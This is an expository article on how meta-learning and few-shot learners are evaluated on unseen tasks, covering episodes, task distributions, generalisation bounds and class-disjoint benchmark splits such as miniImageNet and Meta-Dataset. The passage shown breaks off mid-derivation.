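# Evaluating generalisation to unseen tasks in meta-learning and few-shot learning: task distributions, held-out splits and the assumptions behind guarantees

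## Tasks, episodes and learners that adapt from a few examples

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", uses experience with many learning problems to get better at learning the next one. Ordinary supervised learning deals with one problem at a time. For example, a model trained on thousands of labelled photographs of skin lesions learns to label more photographs of the same kind. A meta-learning system trains on many such problems, each with its own labels, and must then learn a new one from only a handful of labelled examples, which is called few-shot learning. Large language models do something similar, called in-context learning, when they continue the pattern of a few worked examples in a user's prompt.

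Most of the research concerns image recognition, but the methods have other uses. *Advances in MetaDL* (El Baz, Guyon and colleagues, 2022) summarises a keynote talk that gave robotics, the properties of molecules, new diseases and land cover in different regions as examples. In such cases, nobody had data at training time for the problem that matters to the user, or at least this is often so. The natural test is therefore to hold back some problems during training and measure how well the system learns them afterwards. How informative that measurement is depends on what counts as a new problem and how the tester picks it.

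### One image episode, from sampling to score

A *task* is one learning problem, formally a probability distribution over labelled examples, each consisting of an input x and its correct label y. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, also include the set of possible inputs, the set of possible labels and the measure of error in the task, while Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, define a task as a distribution over pairs of small datasets. The choice of definition makes no difference for a single image episode.

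The learner has only samples from the distribution. It adapts to a few labelled examples, the *support set*, and is then scored on further examples of the same task, the *query set*. A sampled support set and its query set together form an *episode*. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) used episodes for training as well as testing, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". They also described tasks as N-way k-shot, meaning N classes with k support examples of each.

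miniImageNet is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. An experimenter might keep 20 of those classes out of training and use them for 5-way 1-shot episodes. For each episode, a program picks five of the 20 at random, perhaps lions, vases, ants, school buses and hourglasses, and numbers them 1 to 5 in arbitrary order, so "3" may mean ant in one episode and something else in the next. It then picks one photograph from each class, and these five labelled photographs are the support set. The query set is 15 other photographs of each class, 75 in all, with their labels hidden. The learner adapts to the support set and then labels the query set. If it gets 39 of the 75 right, its score for the episode is 52%. Blind guessing would give 20% on average, or 1/N with N classes.

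A single episode is weak evidence, since the five classes may happen to be easy to tell apart. The usual procedure is to sample many episodes and report the average accuracy with a confidence interval; *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets it out line by line. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) reports an average accuracy of 49.42%, plus or minus 0.78 percentage points, over 600 episodes of this kind.

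### Two meta-learners

A *meta-learner* is a procedure that uses data from many tasks to produce a learning algorithm for new ones. El Baz and colleagues name three levels. The meta-learner takes in the training tasks and returns a learner. The learner takes in a support set and returns a predictor, and the predictor takes in a query and returns a label. Two well-known methods use quite different learners.

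*Prototypical networks*, the method of Snell and colleagues, use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The learner averages the support points of each class to get the class's prototype, then gives a query the label of the nearest prototype. (With one shot, the prototype is the single support point.) Over many episodes, training adjusts the network so that queries land close to the prototype of their own class and far from the others. Everything learned from earlier tasks is stored in the network's weights, which do not change when a new task arrives.

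The quality of that network matters a great deal. Woerner and colleagues applied the same nearest-prototype rule to a large pretrained image network, without meta-training, and got 87.84% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. Their own meta-learner reached 98.79%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 49.42% of 2017, because their meta-training data include ImageNet, from which miniImageNet is drawn, and they class the benchmark as "in-domain".

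*MAML*, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, fine-tunes from a learned starting point. In Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, the learner is ordinary gradient descent, which nudges a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error. Starting from weights θ, one step on the support set S gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \,\mathrm{loss}_S(\theta),$$

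where α is the size of the step. The meta-learner's job is to choose θ. It does this by measuring the error of the *adapted* weights θ′ on further examples of the same task, and then shifting θ so that this error falls on average across tasks. The starting point need not be good at any task as it stands; it has to be a place from which one or a few steps lead somewhere good. In effect, as Finn and colleagues put it, the method "treats entire tasks as training examples".

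### A learner inside a prompt

An *in-context learner* is a trained model that adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model completes the line with "dog". This example is a flawed test because French vocabulary is common in the training text. The model may have learned the task from the two examples, or it may have recognised a task it already knew.

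Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, removed the ambiguity by inventing the tasks. Each task is a linear function of 20 numbers: a hidden list of 20 weights, w, turns an input x into the output y = w·x, the sum of the inputs each multiplied by its weight. A program draws w at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, draws some inputs in the same way, computes the outputs, and writes down the prompt

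$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_m, y_m, x_{\text{query}}.$$

The model must output w·x_query. In the terms used for the image episode, the function w is the task, the m pairs are the support set, the last input is the query, and each prompt is one episode.

Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on about 32 million such prompts, each with a fresh w, and tested it on new ones. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The best possible method, least squares, recovers w exactly from 20 examples, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. The model can't have just stored the training functions and looked up the closest, because even the best of all 32 million weight lists would leave an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 different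 functions did about as well as the original, though the best of those 10,000 would leave an error of about 0.5.

A transformer with a prompt is also a learning algorithm, though an unusual one. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise. When the examples in the prompt are fixed and only the query varies, the transformer computes a function from inputs to predictions, just as if some algorithm had fitted that function to the examples. We can therefore use the same notation for all three cases, with A for the learner and A(S) for the predictor it produces from the support set S.

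### Three questions that look alike

"Does it generalise?" can mean at least three things, and the linear prompts keep them apart nicely.

One can test generalisation to *new examples of a training task*, where the hidden weights w appeared in training and only the inputs are new. For images, the equivalent is a new set of photographs for a combination of five classes that was used in training.

Same-distribution evaluation tests a learner on *a new task of the same kind*, where w is new but comes from the same distribution as the training functions. Garg and colleagues used it in the experiment above.

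Shifted evaluation tests a learner on *a new task of another kind*, where the function comes from a different source, such as one with weights of a different size or one that gives a curve instead of a straight line. Setlur and colleagues argue that the usual image benchmarks, which build their test tasks from classes absent in training, are shifted evaluations, although many users take them for same-distribution tests.

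A good result on one of these questions does not carry over to the next. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) define separate errors for new prompts from the training tasks and for prompts from fresh tasks, and track both as the number of training prompts grows. Their model is a kernel machine, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts. In one experiment, it trains on 16 linear functions. Its error on the training tasks keeps falling, while its error on fresh tasks falls and then rises again. If only 16 functions ever occur in training, the best strategy for training is to work out which of them produced the prompt, and that strategy works badly on any other function. The model does well on new tasks at an intermediate stage, before it has fully fitted its training problem.

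A model can generalise to new tasks of the kind it was trained on and still fail on tasks of another kind. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions whose weight vectors pointed within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models handled unseen functions inside the permitted region but failed outside it. Above about 120 degrees, they did well in every direction, including those excluded from training. By also varying the number of training functions, Goddard and colleagues found three regimes: models that handle only their training tasks, models that also handle new tasks from the same region, and models that handle tasks from any region.

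That last regime is still confined to linear functions. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a transformer on mathematical functions outside its training range, and the transformer behaved as if it were fitting the prompt with the functions it had already learned. "Another kind" is also a matter of degree. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, tripling the weights raised the error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.028, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, more than half the error of always answering zero.

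*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning "genuinely-novel tasks" in context from merely recovering tasks from training, and argues that an evaluation has to examine, among other things, how the new task relates to the training tasks. With commercial language models, it is often hard to tell which of the two a test measures, because nobody can search all of their training text.

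### Four quantities

The *loss* ℓ is a number that says how bad one prediction is. For the images it can be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so that average loss is the error rate; for the linear prompts it is the squared difference,

$$\ell(\hat y, y) = (\hat y - y)^2,$$

with ŷ the prediction and y the truth.

The *training-task loss* is the average loss measured on the tasks used for training. Suppose there are T of them, with m labelled examples each, and that the examples of task t split into a support set S_t and a query set B_t containing b examples. Then

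$$\hat L(A) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{b}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_t}\ell\big(A(S_t)(x),\,y\big).$$

In the image episode above, m is 80: five support photographs and 75 queries.

The *population loss* is the expected loss on a new task, after learning from a fresh support set. It presupposes a task distribution, Q, from which new tasks come. With P for the new task and E for an average over random draws,

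$$L(A) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(A(S)(x),\,y\big)\big].$$

Li and colleagues use the term "transfer risk" for a learner's average loss on a query after it has adapted to a support set from the same task. The average is taken over random draws of the task, support set and query.

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two,

$$\text{gap}(A) = L(A) - \hat L(A).$$

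If a learner gets 30% of queries wrong on its training tasks and would get 50% wrong on new ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. A small gap means the training-task loss is a good estimate of the loss on new tasks. Both losses can still be high, since a learner that guesses blindly has a gap of about zero.

Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, explain why the support and query examples should be different. For a learner fixed in advance, the loss on separate queries on average equals its expected loss on that task. If the same examples are used for both adapting and scoring, the score also reflects how closely the learner fitted those particular examples. Even with separate queries, the score on these T tasks can still be optimistic, because the meta-learner chose A for doing well on them. L(A) cannot be computed exactly,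 because nobody has the whole of Q, but it can be estimated by the average loss on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing A, provided that those tasks come from Q.

### Two sources of chance

The estimate is random because the episodes are sampled. *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021) describes an episode as two draws, first the classes and then the data given the classes. The first draw affects difficulty because telling lions from school buses is easier than telling one dog breed from another. The second matters too, since once the five classes are fixed, the one support photograph of a lion may be a clear portrait or a distant shape in long grass. Jose and Simeone make the same division for meta-learning in general, distinguishing between uncertainty from having only some of the tasks and uncertainty within each task from having only some of its examples.

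If Snell and colleagues computed the interval for their 2017 result in the usual way, plus or minus 0.78 points over 600 episodes implies that single-episode scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points (0.78 × √600 / 1.96 = 9.7). With 75 queries and an accuracy near one half, the random choice of queries accounts for a standard deviation of at most 5.8 points, or roughly a third of the variance. The remaining two thirds must come from the choice of classes and support photographs. Separating those two would require running several episodes on the same five classes.

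More queries per episode reduce only the query part of the variance. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) analyses the variance trade-off between more queries and more episodes, and its experiments use 120 episodes instead of the customary 600. Only more tasks reduce the variance from the choice of classes, since more photographs of the same five classes leave that choice unchanged. New tasks can be generated at will for the linear prompts, so Garg and colleagues could average over 1,280 test prompts with a new function for each, whereas an image benchmark with 20 held-out classes has no such supply of tasks.

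## Treating tasks as random draws

Statisticians routinely assume a probability distribution over examples. The population loss requires a distribution over whole learning problems, which is a stronger assumption. Most of the theory still uses the version from Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, also starts its formal definition from a distribution over tasks.

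### Baxter's environment

Baxter wanted a machine to acquire its own *inductive bias*, the preferences that let a learner generalise from limited data. In the standard theory, a person supplies this bias by choosing a *hypothesis space* H, the set of functions the learner searches. H must be large enough to contain a good function but small enough for a few examples to single one out. Baxter proposed choosing H using experience with related problems. For instance, straightening and centring handwritten characters helps with every character, so a system could discover this step on some characters and use it on the rest. He recounts an experiment in which a distance measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was used unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

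The model fixes a set of inputs, a set of labels and a loss between 0 and 1. A task P, such as telling the letter A from all other characters, is again a distribution over labelled examples. The *environment* is a distribution Q over such tasks. For a system that reads handwriting, Q puts nearly all its probability on character problems; for one that recognises faces, on face problems. The data then arise in two stages:

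1. Nature draws T tasks, P₁ to P_T, independently from Q.
2. From each task P_t, it draws m examples independently.

The result is a table with T rows, one per task, and m examples in each row. (Baxter keeps the rows equally long mainly to simplify the analysis.) The learner sees the table but neither Q nor any of the P_t, and it must pick one hypothesis space from a given family of them. Its goal is to make the following quantity small:

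$$L^*(H)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell\big(h(x),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the lowest expected loss that any function in H can reach on one task. The outer part averages this over tasks. A value near zero means H contains a good function for almost every task that Q produces.

The learner cannot compute L\*(H), so it estimates it from the table. For each row, it finds the lowest average loss that a function in H achieves on those m examples, then averages these losses over the T rows. Baxter notes that this estimate is biased. It is too low on average because the learner selects and scores each function on the same examples. His main theorem, one of the bounds on the loss on a new task, gives values of T and m large enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ.

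### A good hypothesis space is not yet a good learner

Baxter's objective gives the search for the best function the whole of P to work with, whereas a real learner has m examples. Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, works with the population loss L(A) instead and compares the two. If A always picks its function from H, then

$$L^*(H)\le L(A),$$

because no choice based on a sample can beat the best function in the space. A bound on L(A) is therefore also a bound on Baxter's objective, but the reverse does not hold. As Maurer points out, a small L\*(H) does not guarantee generalisation, since the learner may fail to find the best function from a finite sample.

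The difference can be as large as that between zero error and random guessing. Suppose each task labels a million inputs 0 or 1 by fair coin tosses, and H contains every possible labelling. H then includes a function with no errors for every task, so L\*(H) = 0. A learner that has seen ten examples knows only those ten labels and gets about half of the others wrong, so its population loss is about 0.5.

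The linear prompts of Garg and colleagues are a less artificial example. If H is the set of all linear functions of 20 inputs, every task has a perfect solution in H, so Baxter's objective is again 0. But fewer than 20 examples do not determine the weights. With error scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1, the best possible learner has an expected error of 1 − m/20 after m < 20 examples, which is 0.95 after one example and 0.75 after five.

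Adding functions to H can never raise L\*(H), so by this measure alone the largest space is always best. To be useful, though, a learned space must also be small. Baxter shows separately that the number of examples sufficient for a new task grows with the size of the chosen space. He also concedes that some guesswork remains, because someone has to choose the family of spaces from which the learner picks. He argues that this takes much less knowledge than choosing the space directly, since one can assume that some small set of features serves all the tasks without knowing which features they are.

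### Episodes and prompts

Baxter's second stage draws a task's examples independently, which does not quite describe an image episode. If a task has five equally common classes, five independent examples would include each class exactly once with probability 5!/5⁵, or just under 4%, but a 5-way 1-shot support set always does. Setlur and colleagues use a definition that removes this mismatch. They treat a task as a distribution over pairs of a support set and a query set, and any rule may generate the pair. In the usual benchmarks, each ordered list of classes is one task, so 64 training classes give about 915 million 5-way tasks.

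Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, define a task as a distribution over episodes, each of which has its own distribution of examples. Under this definition, an analyst could count all five-way problems about dog breeds as a single task. The same photographs can yield hundreds of millions of tasks or a few dozen, so any statement about "the number of training tasks" depends on how tasks are defined.

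*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) describes a procedure for generating prompts. The procedure first draws a type of task from a finite list, for instance linear functions or curves built from a fixed set of components, and then draws one function of that type. It builds the prompt from this function much as Garg and colleagues do, but adds random noise to the outputs. The first two draws make up Q, and the function with its inputs and noise makes up P. Test prompts come from the same procedure, and Wakayama and Suzuki average the loss over all prompt lengths up to a maximum.

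Under squared loss, the best prediction is the *posterior mean*, the average of the candidate functions' values at the query, weighted by each function's probability given the examples. The loss of any trained model is then exactly the sum of the "Bayes gap" and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the model's average squared distance from the posterior mean, and better training can shrink it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the function that remains after seeing the examples, which no model can remove. In the linear case above, the error of 0.75 after five examples is entirely posterior variance.

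### The task distribution as a prior

How a predictor should weight the candidate functions depends on how common each was before any examples arrived, which Q determines. In Bayesian statistics, such a distribution is called a prior, and it usually expresses someone's beliefs. In his 1998 book chapter *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (reposted in 2020), Baxter calls Q an "objective" prior because one can sample from it. Q is unknown to the learner, but the learner can assign probabilities to a set of candidate priors, update those probabilities as tasks arrive, and use the result as its prior for the next task.

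Suppose each patient is a task, and the hidden quantity is the patient's true resting pulse. True pulses vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and single readings vary around a patient's true pulse with the same standard deviation. If a new patient has one reading of 90, the best estimate is 80, halfway between the reading and the average of 70. After four readings that average 90, the best estimate is 86, because the patient's own data now carry four fifths of the weight. A learner that does not know the average true pulse can estimate it from earlier patients.

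Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning*, study the general form of this example, in which each task is a linear function and Q is a Gaussian distribution over its weights. They show that any predictor can be rewritten as one that guesses the mean of Q and puts that guess into the formula for the posterior mean. So when only the mean is unknown, learning across tasks amounts to estimating it.

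Baxter's chapter also puts a price on not knowing Q. Suppose that a numbers describe what is particular to each task and b numbers describe what all the tasks share. A learner that studies T tasks together pays, for each task, a cumulative cost of roughly

$$\frac{\log m}{2}\left(a+\frac{b}{T}\right)$$

when m is large. The cost is the extra information it needs to predict m examples in turn, compared with someone who already knows the task. A learner that knew Q would pay the same without the term b/T. With a = 20 and b = 10,000, the bracket is 10,020 for a single task, 120 for a hundred tasks and 30 for a thousand. The result requires that the true Q be among the learner's candidates.

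Meta-learning also requires the tasks to have something in common. Konobeev and colleagues observe that if the theory allows a rich enough class of environments, the worst case is an environment of unrelated tasks, where the best meta-learner does about as well as a good ordinary learner. Maurer makes a related point using the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no algorithm beats another when all possible tasks are weighted equally. Meta-learning can escape this limit because the task distribution Q does not weight all tasks equally, but its advantage holds only on average over Q.

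### Why examples of an unknown task are correlated

Baxter's model draws the m examples of a task independently, but this independence is conditional on the task. Consider a patient whose true pulse is known to be 80. If the first reading is 95, the second is no more likely to be high than before. Now take a patient about whom nothing is known. A first reading of 95 suggests a fast pulse, and so makes a high second reading more likely. In the example, the correlation between two readings of an unknown patient is 0.5, since half of the total variance comes from differences between patients. In the linear model of Konobeev and colleagues, two outputs of the same unknown task, at inputs x and x′, have covariance

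$$x^{\top}\Sigma\,x',$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the task weights under Q. The noise contributes nothing to this.

Few-shot learning depends on the correlation between examples of the same unknown task. If those examples were independent, the support set would carry no information about the queries.

The correlation also affects how much evidence a dataset contains. If a researcher estimates the average pulse in the population from 100 readings from each of 10 patients, the standard error is about 3.2 beats. With one reading from each of 1,000 patients, it would be about 0.45. For this reason Maurer treats the whole sample from a task as a single data point, so a table of T rows counts as T independent observations, however long the rows are.

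In the model, the examples are independent once the function is fixed, so their order carries no information. Wakayama and Suzuki rely on this when they analyse a simplified transformer that just averages over the examples in its prompt. They acknowledge that order can matter when the examples depend on one another, as successive lines of a conversation do.

### What the average means for a single task

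A low population loss is compatible with bad results on many tasks. Suppose the mean loss is 0.1. If more than 20% of tasks had a loss of 0.5 or more, those tasks alone would push the mean above 0.1, so the share can be at most 20%. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which for any threshold γ above zero gives

$$\Pr_{P\sim Q}\big[\text{loss on }P\ge\gamma\big]\le\frac{L(A)}{\gamma}.$$

Baxter applies the inequality to his objective to bound the share of tasks he calls "bad". If the mean is estimated with error up to ε, the numerator becomes the estimate plus ε, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

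The limit of 20% is attainable. A learner could make no errors on four fifths of the tasks and do no better than chance on the rest, if these are yes-or-no problems. The mean would be the same if it failed completely on 10% of tasks and made no errors on the others, or if it had a loss of exactly 0.1 on every task. The loss on a task is also an average over support sets, but a user usually has only one, so an unlucky choice of examples can give a poor result even on an easy task.

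Rare tasks barely affect the mean error. A task with a probability of one in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to it, even if the learner gets everything wrong. Collins and colleagues argue that methods which minimise the average error can therefore do arbitrarily badly on rare or difficult tasks. They consider this unacceptable in applications such as face recognition across demographic groups, where the rare tasks may all concern the same people.

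### Does anyone draw the tasks?

Q is often the analyst's invention, although we have so far treated it as something that exists and produces tasks. For the linear prompts, a program does draw tasks from Q, but no user needs those tasks solved. Tasks involving new diseases do matter, but nobody draws them from a fixed distribution.

In meta-reinforcement learning, agents learn to pick up new control problems by trial and error. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task distribution in this field as "poorly defined" and often hand-crafted with the target task in mind. The paper also reports that results were very sensitive to the distribution. Agents trained on too wide a distribution could not specialise, while those trained on too narrow a one adapted poorly to problems only slightly outside it.

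In language research, supervised meta-learning often creates its task distribution by sub-sampling the class labels of one fixed dataset, according to *Diverse Distributions of Self-Supervised Tasks for Meta-Learning in NLP* (2021). Another method creates tasks from unlabelled text by choosing a few words, blanking them out of sentences and asking which word is missing from each. This produces an enormous number of tasks, but the method's design determines how likely each one is. Setlur and colleagues note that for image benchmarks, the distribution that generates the tasks is not even explicit. In such cases, the "expected loss on a new task" is an average over tasks drawn by a procedure the researcher set up, and it may not indicate how well a model will do on the tasks people bring to it.

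Maurer's bounds hold for every Q, so nobody has to specify it. But they still require that a single Q produced both the old tasks and the new one by independent draws, which the objection disputes.

A better reply is to choose a sampling unit that exists in the world. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, do this for federated learning, in which many devices jointly train a model while their data stay where they are. Each device, or "client", has its own distribution of data, and the clients come from a large population, most of which may never take part in training. Here "a new task" simply means another user. Yuan and colleagues hold out some of the clients, for example 20%, and also some of the data of each remaining client. The difference in loss between the held-out clients and the new data of participating clients is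 what they call the participation gap. They found significant gaps in all six of their image and text problems. (Their models do not adapt to each client, but the same split works for models that do.)

The handwriting experiment by Yuan and colleagues is good evidence that the choice of unit matters. The participation gap was clear when each client was a real writer. It almost disappeared when the researchers made up clients by giving each a random mix of digits, even though these clients differed more from one another in their labels. The made-up clients lacked the differences in handwriting between real writers, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that new users pose no problem.

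Setlur and colleagues use handwriting in the same way, randomly dividing about 3,500 writers into training, validation and test tasks. Their second example, online shoppers, is less convincing because each "shopper" is a pair of shoe attributes chosen from 36, with all pairs equally likely, and real customers presumably do not choose shoes this way.

Even when the tasks are real users, the analyst must decide how to weight them. Yuan and colleagues allow clients to be weighted equally or by how much data they have, which gives two different averages. The clients who take part must also be a random sample of the population. If people with old phones seldom connect, few of them will appear in either the training or the held-out tasks, and the measured gap will not show it.

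The other reply is to limit the loss on the worst task instead of the average loss. Collins and colleagues minimise the largest loss among the observed tasks, which is equivalent to minimising the loss under the least favourable mixture of them. Their guarantee for new tasks covers mixtures of the observed tasks. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, compromise by keeping Q but averaging only over the tasks with the highest losses.

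In worst-case training, one impossible task can determine the maximum, so that improving on other tasks gains nothing. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by measuring how far the agent falls short of the best achievable result on each task and minimising the largest shortfall over a family of tasks. A task on which nobody can do well then no longer dominates. This method doesn't require specifying how probable each task is, but someone still has to decide which tasks belong to the family.

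## How image benchmarks split classes into training and held-out tasks

In an image benchmark, a program draws each task from classes that a person has chosen. The usual method, a class-disjoint split, divides the classes in a large collection of labelled pictures into three groups that do not overlap. The meta-learner trains on episodes from the training classes. Researchers use episodes from the validation classes to choose settings and pick the best version of the model, then report its accuracy on episodes from the test classes. Every test task therefore involves classes absent from training, but how much these differ from the training classes depends on how the person divided them.

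### Random splits

The first miniImageNet split was not fully random. Vinyals and colleagues chose 100 classes at random from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then used the first 80 for training and the last 20 for testing. Their list follows the classes' catalogue numbers, which come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Animals have lower numbers than objects, foods and plants, so all the animals ended up in training, and the test classes are mostly objects and foods.

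The version of miniImageNet now in common use has 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test classes, and comes from a 2017 paper by Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle. CIFAR-FS is a similar benchmark made from CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Setlur and colleagues describe the splits in both benchmarks as random partitions of the classes.

The 915 million 5-way tasks mentioned earlier follow from having 64 choices of class for label 1, 63 for label 2, and so on:

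$$64\times 63\times 62\times 61\times 60 = 914{,}941{,}440.$$

The training classes form about 7.6 million different sets of five, ignoring how the classes are numbered. The 20 test classes form 15,504 such sets, or 1,860,480 tasks if different numberings count separately. Each test class appears in a quarter of the sets.

A random split puts closely related classes in both the training and held-out sets. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, point out that the usual miniImageNet split trains on pipe organs and tests on electric guitars. In a talk that El Baz and colleagues summarise, Vinyals himself asked whether recognising a husky is much of a challenge after seeing many other dogs.

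### Splits by category and by alphabet

Ren and colleagues made tieredImageNet to keep related classes in the same split. It has 608 ImageNet classes in 34 broad categories, such as "musical instrument", and each category goes entirely to training, validation or testing. They dropped any class that belonged to more than one category. FC100 similarly splits CIFAR-100 by groups of related classes.

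Assigning whole categories to training or testing separates related classes only if the categories are broad enough. In tieredImageNet, hounds and terriers are training categories, sporting dogs are for validation, and working dogs are for testing. Ren and colleagues chose test categories that vary in their similarity to the training categories. They acknowledge that working dogs are fairly similar to some training categories, whereas geological formations are quite different.

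Vinyals and colleagues had already shown how much the choice of held-out classes can affect accuracy. Using all of ImageNet, they held out 118 random classes in one split and all 118 dog breeds in another. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, their method scored 93.2% on the random classes and 58.8% on the dogs. The dog photographs can be told apart, since a network trained on every class got about 99% on both sets. The dog split was different in two ways. Its training classes included no dogs, and its test tasks required separating five similar classes after training on random mixtures. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that the second difference caused the drop and suggested training on episodes of similar classes, which they left for later work.

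Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Its creators intended a split by alphabet, with 30 alphabets for training and 20 for testing. Vinyals and colleagues instead trained on 1,200 characters and tested on the rest, mixing alphabets within an episode. They also rotated the drawings by multiples of 90 degrees, and Ren and colleagues count each rotation as a separate class, which gives 6,492 classes. Ren and colleagues' class lists for the Vinyals split follow alphabet boundaries almost exactly, although researchers usually call it a split by character. Only Gurmukhi has characters in both training and testing, so the mixing of alphabets within episodes is the bigger difference from the original design.

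| Benchmark | Unit that goes to one side | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 2016 | class, in catalogue order | 80 / none / 20 classes |
| miniImageNet, usual version | class, at random | 64 / 16 / 20 classes |
| CIFAR-FS | class, at random | 20 test classes |
| tieredImageNet | category | 351 / 97 / 160 classes |
| FC100 | group of related classes | 20 test classes |
| Omniglot, as in Meta-Dataset | alphabet | 25 / 5 / 20 alphabets |
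| Meta-Dataset | class in eight datasets; two datasets whole | about 70 / 15 / 15% of classes in the eight |

### Meta-Dataset and its episodes

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image collections, including ImageNet, Omniglot, birds, fungi, aircraft and quick sketches. It keeps two, German traffic signs and the everyday objects of MSCOCO, entirely out of training. The other eight each contribute some classes to training, validation and testing. The ImageNet split follows the WordNet hierarchy, with all carnivores used for validation and all devices for testing, which leaves 712 classes for training.

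They also objected to episodes that always have five classes with the same number of examples each, since real problems vary in the number of classes and in the number of examples per class.

1. It picks one dataset, with equal probability for each.
2. It picks N classes from the relevant group. For most datasets, N is a random number from 5 to 50, or up to the number available if that is smaller, and the classes are random too. For Omniglot, the program first picks an alphabet and takes all characters from it. For ImageNet, it picks a point in the hierarchy with between 5 and 392 classes below it, and uses those classes, or a random 50 if there are more. An episode can therefore consist of similar breeds or of very different things.
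3. It sets the number of query images, q, which is the same for every class. With n_c for the number of images in class c,

$$q=\min\Big\{10,\ \min_c \lfloor n_c/2\rfloor\Big\}.$$

4. It sets a target size for the support set,

$$s=\min\Big\{500,\ \sum_c \big\lceil \beta\,\min\{100,\;n_c-q\}\big\rceil\Big\},$$

where β is a random number between 0 and 1. A small β produces a task with few examples even when the dataset has many.

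5. It divides the support set among the classes roughly in proportion to their size in the dataset. Class c gets

$$k_c=\min\Big\{\Big\lfloor \frac{u_c n_c}{\sum_{j}u_{j}n_{j}}\,(s-N)\Big\rfloor+1,\ \ n_c-q\Big\}$$

examples, where the random factor u_c lies between one half and two.

6. It draws that many images of each class at random.

For example, if five kinds of flower have 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 photographs, each gets 10 query images. With β at 0.1, the target is 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 34 support images. If every u_c is 1, the classes get 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 support images, which total 31 instead of 34 because of rounding down.

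These steps define a task distribution explicitly, including choices that are easy to overlook. Because each dataset has an equal probability of being chosen, traffic signs, with 43 classes, count as much in an overall average as fungi, with nearly 1,500. The rule for dividing the support set is based on a hypothesis from Triantafillou and colleagues that classes common in a dataset are also common in the world.

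Holding out classes and holding out whole datasets test different things. Triantafillou and colleagues trained prototypical networks first on ImageNet alone, then on the training classes of all eight training datasets. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 79.6% on new Omniglot characters and from 49.0% to 64.9% on new categories of sketches. On the two datasets held out entirely, it fell slightly, from 47.1% to 46.5% for traffic signs and from 41.0% to 39.9% for MSCOCO. Accuracy improved mostly on new classes from datasets that look unlike ImageNet but had contributed other classes to training.

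### Do the training and test tasks have the same distribution?

Setlur and colleagues classify these benchmarks as shifted evaluations, arguing that the training and test tasks could not plausibly all be independent draws from a single distribution.

Suppose that a program did draw all 5-way tasks from the 100 miniImageNet classes. The probability that one task stays within the 64 training classes would be

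$$\frac{64\times 63\times 62\times 61\times 60}{100\times 99\times 98\times 97\times 96}\approx 0.101.$$

The probability that 1,000 independent tasks would all do so is about 0.101 to the power 1,000, or roughly 10⁻⁹⁹⁴. Training uses far more than 1,000 tasks, and the test tasks would also have to avoid all 64 classes.

One might reply that the tasks come from a much larger pool, of which the 100 classes are only a part. Setlur and colleagues cover this with a proof in two cases. If the pool is small compared with the number of tasks, the training tasks and the test tasks would each include more than half of its classes, so they would have to overlap. For a pool of M equally common classes and N-way tasks, the probability of no overlap is at most

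$$4\,(1-N/M)^{T},$$

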